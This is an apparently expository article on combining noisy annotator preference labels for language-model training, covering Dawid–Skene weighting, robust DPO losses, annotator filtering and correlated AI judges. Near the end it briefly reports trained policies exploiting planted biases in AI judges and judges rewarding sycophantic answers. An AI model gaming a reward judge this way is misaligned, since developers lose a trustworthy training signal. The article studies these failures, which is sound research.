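| All three choose long | 40 | 0 | long | long |
| Ana and Ben long, Cara short | 4 | 20 | long | long |
| Ana and Ben split, Cara long | 6 | 0 | long | long |
| Ana and Ben split, Cara short | 0 | 6 | short | long |
| Ana and Ben short, Cara long | 0 | 4 | short | short |
| All three choose short | 0 | 20 | short | short |

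Ana and Ben are each right on 74 pairs, and Cara is right on 92. But the first error tables are based on comparing each person with the majority, which Ana and Ben usually form. Their estimated accuracy is therefore 94% each, while Cara's is 72%. Cara's estimate falls to 68% by the time the procedure converges.

The long response is actually better in 50 pairs, but a simple majority vote favours it in 70 and the method's final labels favour it in 76. The extra six are pairs where Ana and Ben split and Cara correctly chose the short response. The method labels these for the long response because Ana's and Ben's votes cancel, Cara's vote gets little weight, and by then the method estimates that long responses win 73% of the time. If the team then dropped Cara as unreliable, average agreement between annotators would rise from 73% to 88%, and the share of votes for long responses from 63% to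 70%.

This happens because Ana and Ben make their mistakes on the same pairs. If each wrongly chose long responses just as often, but independently of the other, the error tables would show the habit once there were enough pairs. When Ana and Ben chose the long response and Cara chose the short one, the method would then give the short response a 73% chance of being better and pick it over the majority's choice.

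The method can therefore correct a personal leaning. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose error rates differed between two classes. The method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. But *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes annotators behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent once the true label is known. Drifting standards break the first assumption, and a shared leaning can break the second.

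### Reliability weighting in preference training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid–Skene method to preference pairs. Their system, reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), estimates how often each annotator correctly recognises that the first response is better, that the second is better, or that they tie. It drops the pairs it classes as ties and trains on the rest with this weight on each pair's loss:

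weight = ½(tanh(1 − H) + 1)

The entropy H is 0 when all the annotators who chose a side agree, and 1 when their votes, weighted by reliability, split evenly. With four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 split gets 0.59 and a 2–2 split gets 0.50, so disagreement lowers a pair's influence by less than half.

The researchers used 10,461 pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and compared each with a version trained on labels that gave all annotators equal weight. The table shows some of the win rates with and without RGPO. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of test prompts, and an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

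| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO, MultiPref | 39.5 → 40.7 | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO, MultiPref | 49.7 → 51.2 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO, MultiPref | 69.1 → 85.4 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO, HelpSteer2 | 29.0 → 29.4 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 |

Across all the combinations, 32 of 36 win rates rose. Most of the DPO gains were small, and it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from judging annotators better. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so RGPO also trained on fewer close calls. When the researchers kept the agreement weights but used equal voting for the labels, Llama did no better overall than with ordinary DPO. Removing votes that annotators had marked as unsure helped less than RGPO, but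 it removed only 4% of the votes. A fairer comparison would use a simpler rule to drop as many close pairs as RGPO does.

Huang and colleagues measured quality but did not test for bias. MultiPref would be a good dataset for such a test, since its annotators strongly favour long responses. The win rates give only a rough hint of whether RGPO made answers longer. For Qwen with SimPO, the ordinary win rate was below the length-controlled one before RGPO and above it afterwards, as one would expect if the answers had become longer. For Llama with DPO, the length-controlled rate rose more than the ordinary one, which suggests the answers became shorter.

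RGPO's error tables also record whether the first or second response won, not whether the longer one did. If the longer response appears equally often in both positions, the tables can't show that an annotator prefers length. That preference only makes the annotator look less reliable, or more reliable if most other annotators share it.

The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, as does *RE-PO* (2025), another system that estimates annotators' reliability. Huang and colleagues describe their version of this preference as a statistical summary of conflicting votes, not an objectively correct answer. But in one of the pairs that RGPO rated least reliable, the votes split 2–2 over advice on keeping food warm, and people can disagree about that without anyone making a mistake.

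### Loss functions that correct for flips

Some methods leave the labels alone and change the loss instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two of them. Let ℓ be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, ℓ′ the loss for the opposite label, and r the flip rate. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the two losses, and the researchers' own robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts one from the other:

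cDPO loss = (1 − r)ℓ + rℓ′

rDPO loss = [(1 − r)ℓ − rℓ′]/(1 − 2r)

When preference labels are flipped at random, the rDPO loss equals, on average, the loss that clean labels would have given. The cDPO loss makes the model less confident but doesn't correct for the flips.

The next table applies both losses to two earlier examples. In the first, 80% of people prefer response A and random errors flip 20% of the labels. In the second, people have no preference about length, but 10% of all labels wrongly favour the longer response and none wrongly favour the shorter one. Both losses use the correct overall error rate.

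| | Score gap for A, random flips | Score gap for the longer response, one-way errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.39 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| cDPO | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| rDPO | 1.39 | 0.51 |

rDPO recovers the true preference exactly when flips are random, but it makes the bias worse when the errors all go one way. It adjusts the observed preference for long responses as if random flips had shrunk a real one, which enlarges the bias. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy under rDPO would favour the longer response by about 165 to 1, compared with 58 to 1 under ordinary DPO. The cDPO loss reduces the bias to 25 to 1, but only because it weakens every preference, including the real ones.

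The experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues fit the first case. They flipped 40% of preference labels at random and trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. The average reward was 0.99 out of 1 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. Training on clean labels also gave 0.99. Outside such experiments the developer doesn't know the flip rate, so the researchers suggest choosing the value that works best on held-out data. If that data contains the same one-way errors, this check won't reveal them.

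Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that a single flip rate is unrealistic because errors depend on what people are judging. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from the responses' lengths, how predictable the text is and how far apart the model scores them. It uses the average length and the absolute difference in length, which are the same whichever response won. It can therefore estimate a higher flip rate when lengths differ greatly, but it cannot detect that the mistakes favour the longer response. Even with the correct error rate for such pairs, it would produce the same gap of 0.51 as rDPO.

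Another approach is to find individual labels that the model contradicts. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* first trains a model with ordinary DPO, then reduces the weight of labels that strongly conflict with it, or even reverses them. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its models outperformed DPO trained on clean labels. But its proof requires the first round of training to move the model in the right direction. If that round has already taught the model a bias shared across many labels, the labels that look wrong may be the ones that go against that bias.

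The paper also proves a limit on how accurately any method can tell whether a single label was flipped. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and the method is given this figure. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, even the best method will be wrong 20% of the time, because a vote for B could be a slip or a sincere minority opinion.

Methods that correct for errors by the automatic checkers used in reinforcement learning have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's typical mistakes, even when researchers gave it the true error rates. They found that only rechecking the keys helped.

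### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting answers from people who have no opinion on the question, revising the task when answers depend on its wording, and keeping genuine disagreements. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *You Are What You Annotate* that settling on one correct label for hate speech ignores under-represented groups who disagree with the majority. For example, a term that seems harmless to white annotators may offend Black or Asian annotators.

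The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "inconsistent" can mean disagreeing with other people or contradicting oneself. Removing people who disagree with the rest would exclude Cara, the most accurate of the three. A test of self-consistency would keep Cara if Cara's judgments are stable, but it would also keep Ana and Ben if the same long responses mislead them every time.

Even a test of self-consistency can filter out one viewpoint more than another, because people with weak preferences contradict themselves more often. In an earlier example, 80% of annotators mildly prefer response B and choose it 73% of the time, while 20% strongly prefer A and almost never choose B. If a team shows annotators the same comparison twice and drops everyone who changes their answer, it loses 39% of the mild majority and hardly anyone from the minority. The minority's share of the pool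 rises from 20% to 29%, so its opinions count for more on every other question.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a repeat test also misses annotators who consistently misread a criterion such as "helpful".

Filtering can still improve a model. In the intensive-care study, a model trained on the majority vote of the consultants whose grades were easiest to predict performed better than one trained on the majority vote of all 11. The finding that filtering changes up to 18.6% of harm verdicts suggests that the decision to filter matters, but it doesn't show which verdicts were right. A team could test a filter's effect by training one model after filtering and several others after removing the same number of annotators at random, then comparing the models on pairs that differ only in length or dialect.

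### Models that predict each annotator's labels

A developer can also keep everyone's labels and train the model to predict how each person would answer. Deng and colleagues represented each annotator with a set of learned numbers, called an embedding, which the model combines with the text. They tested this on eight datasets, including some on emotion, hate speech and humour. The table shows how often a BERT model predicted the label a particular person gave.

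| Dataset | Annotators | Text only | With annotator embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 82 | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 1,059 | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| Offensive language in several domains | 819 | 75.1% | 75.7% |

The gains were larger for emotion and humour, where personal reactions matter more. Adding the annotator's ID number to the text made predictions worse, so including the annotator's identity doesn't automatically improve a model.

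The test involved the same annotators as the training data. Most of a chatbot's users did not contribute to that data, so a developer still has to decide whose judgment the model should predict for them. Averaging the annotators' predicted answers is a form of voting, so it brings back the problems of combining judgments from people who disagree. If every annotator favours long responses, the model's predictions for each of them will also favour long responses.

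The more recent results for BA-DPO (2026) support the same conclusion, since modelling each person's deviation barely changed the policy. Annotator-level models are therefore more useful for serving people with different tastes than for removing a bias those people share. Distributional preference learning has the same limit, because a shared bias doesn't widen the range of scores.

### Collecting labels so that the cause can be measured

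Many of these disputes persist because datasets rarely include the information needed to settle them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building in checks when collecting labels, such as repeated items, reworded items and random presentation order. They also recommend collecting data on annotators that lets researchers check whether people interpret a term such as "helpful" in the same way. The table adds several designs that follow from earlier sections.

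| Design | What it can reveal or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden repeats, days apart | People who contradict themselves | Stable leanings |
| The same request in different words | Effects of wording | Leanings that don't depend on wording |
| Random order of responses | Prevents a habit of choosing the first response from favouring one kind of response | Preferences for content or style |
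| Random assignment of items to annotators | Prevents a crew's habits from becoming tied to a subject | Leanings that all crews share |
| Some items judged by every crew | Differences between crews | Leanings that all crews share |
| Pairs that differ only in one feature | A shared leaning towards that feature | Features nobody thought to test |

Only the last design would have exposed Ana and Ben without outside help. A team could pad some good answers with words that add nothing, then count how often annotators choose the padded version. Because the team already knows the padding is worthless, this test provides the outside information that votes alone lack.

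Measuring how consistent each annotator is costs much more than measuring the pool as a whole. Suppose 100 people give 10,000 labels, and annotators repeat their choice 68% of the time, as in the small test described earlier. About 500 hidden repeats, or 5% more labels, would measure the pool's overall rate to within about 4 percentage points. Measuring one person's rate to within 10 points would take about 84 repeats, or 8,400 for the whole pool, which nearly doubles the cost. Most teams can therefore afford to find out whether self-inconsistency is a problem, but not to rank everyone by it. Repeats are also an imperfect measure, since an annotator may change an answer because they have learned something since giving the first one.

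Comparing individual annotators requires a stable ID for each one. HelpSteer2 has no such IDs, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list of annotations instead. The same position may not always belong to the same person, which makes the resulting reliability scores hard to interpret.

Codes also create a privacy risk. Someone who judges hundreds of responses about religion, politics or sex leaves a detailed record of their views, and adding age, location and occupation could make them identifiable. This matters especially for workers who depend on the contractor for their next project. A company could keep the codes internal and publish only summaries, such as repeat rates and differences between crews, but then outside researchers could not fit annotator-level models or check the company's analysis.

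### AI judges and written rules

Language models can replace human annotators at low cost and often give the same answer each time. Developers may also combine judges from different companies, hoping that their mistakes will differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine are older than today's leading models.

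Three of the tasks came from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each item. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose the more plausible of two explanations. In a fourth task, RewardBench, they choose the better of two chatbot responses.

Kohli calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

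effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Expected if independent |
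|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors on MNLI more alike, and choosing one judge per company didn't help. Dawid–Skene did slightly better than a majority vote on AlphaNLI but slightly worse on MNLI, which Kohli attributes to the correlated errors.

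Some of the judges' shared errors favored one label. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 51% of the wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of the dataset. A model trained on this panel's labels could learn to predict "contradiction" too often, but Kohli didn't train one.

Groups of ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the ChaosNLI tasks. This comparison favours people because Kohli drew the labels from the combined answers of all annotators instead of following individuals, and defined the correct answer as the one most people gave. A mistake shared by most people therefore counts as correct. In the tests described earlier, AI judges also favoured sycophantic responses more than people did.

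A written scoring guide can make annotators apply the same standard, and the retina study suggests that precise criteria can reduce the effect of personal habits. But annotators who follow the guide may still reward the wrong things. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which AI judges used written criteria to score medical answers during training. A weak judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly counted as met, and that share grew to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges who didn't use the criteria still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

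Consistency can even make a flaw easier to exploit, as the keyword experiments showed. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. The policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.
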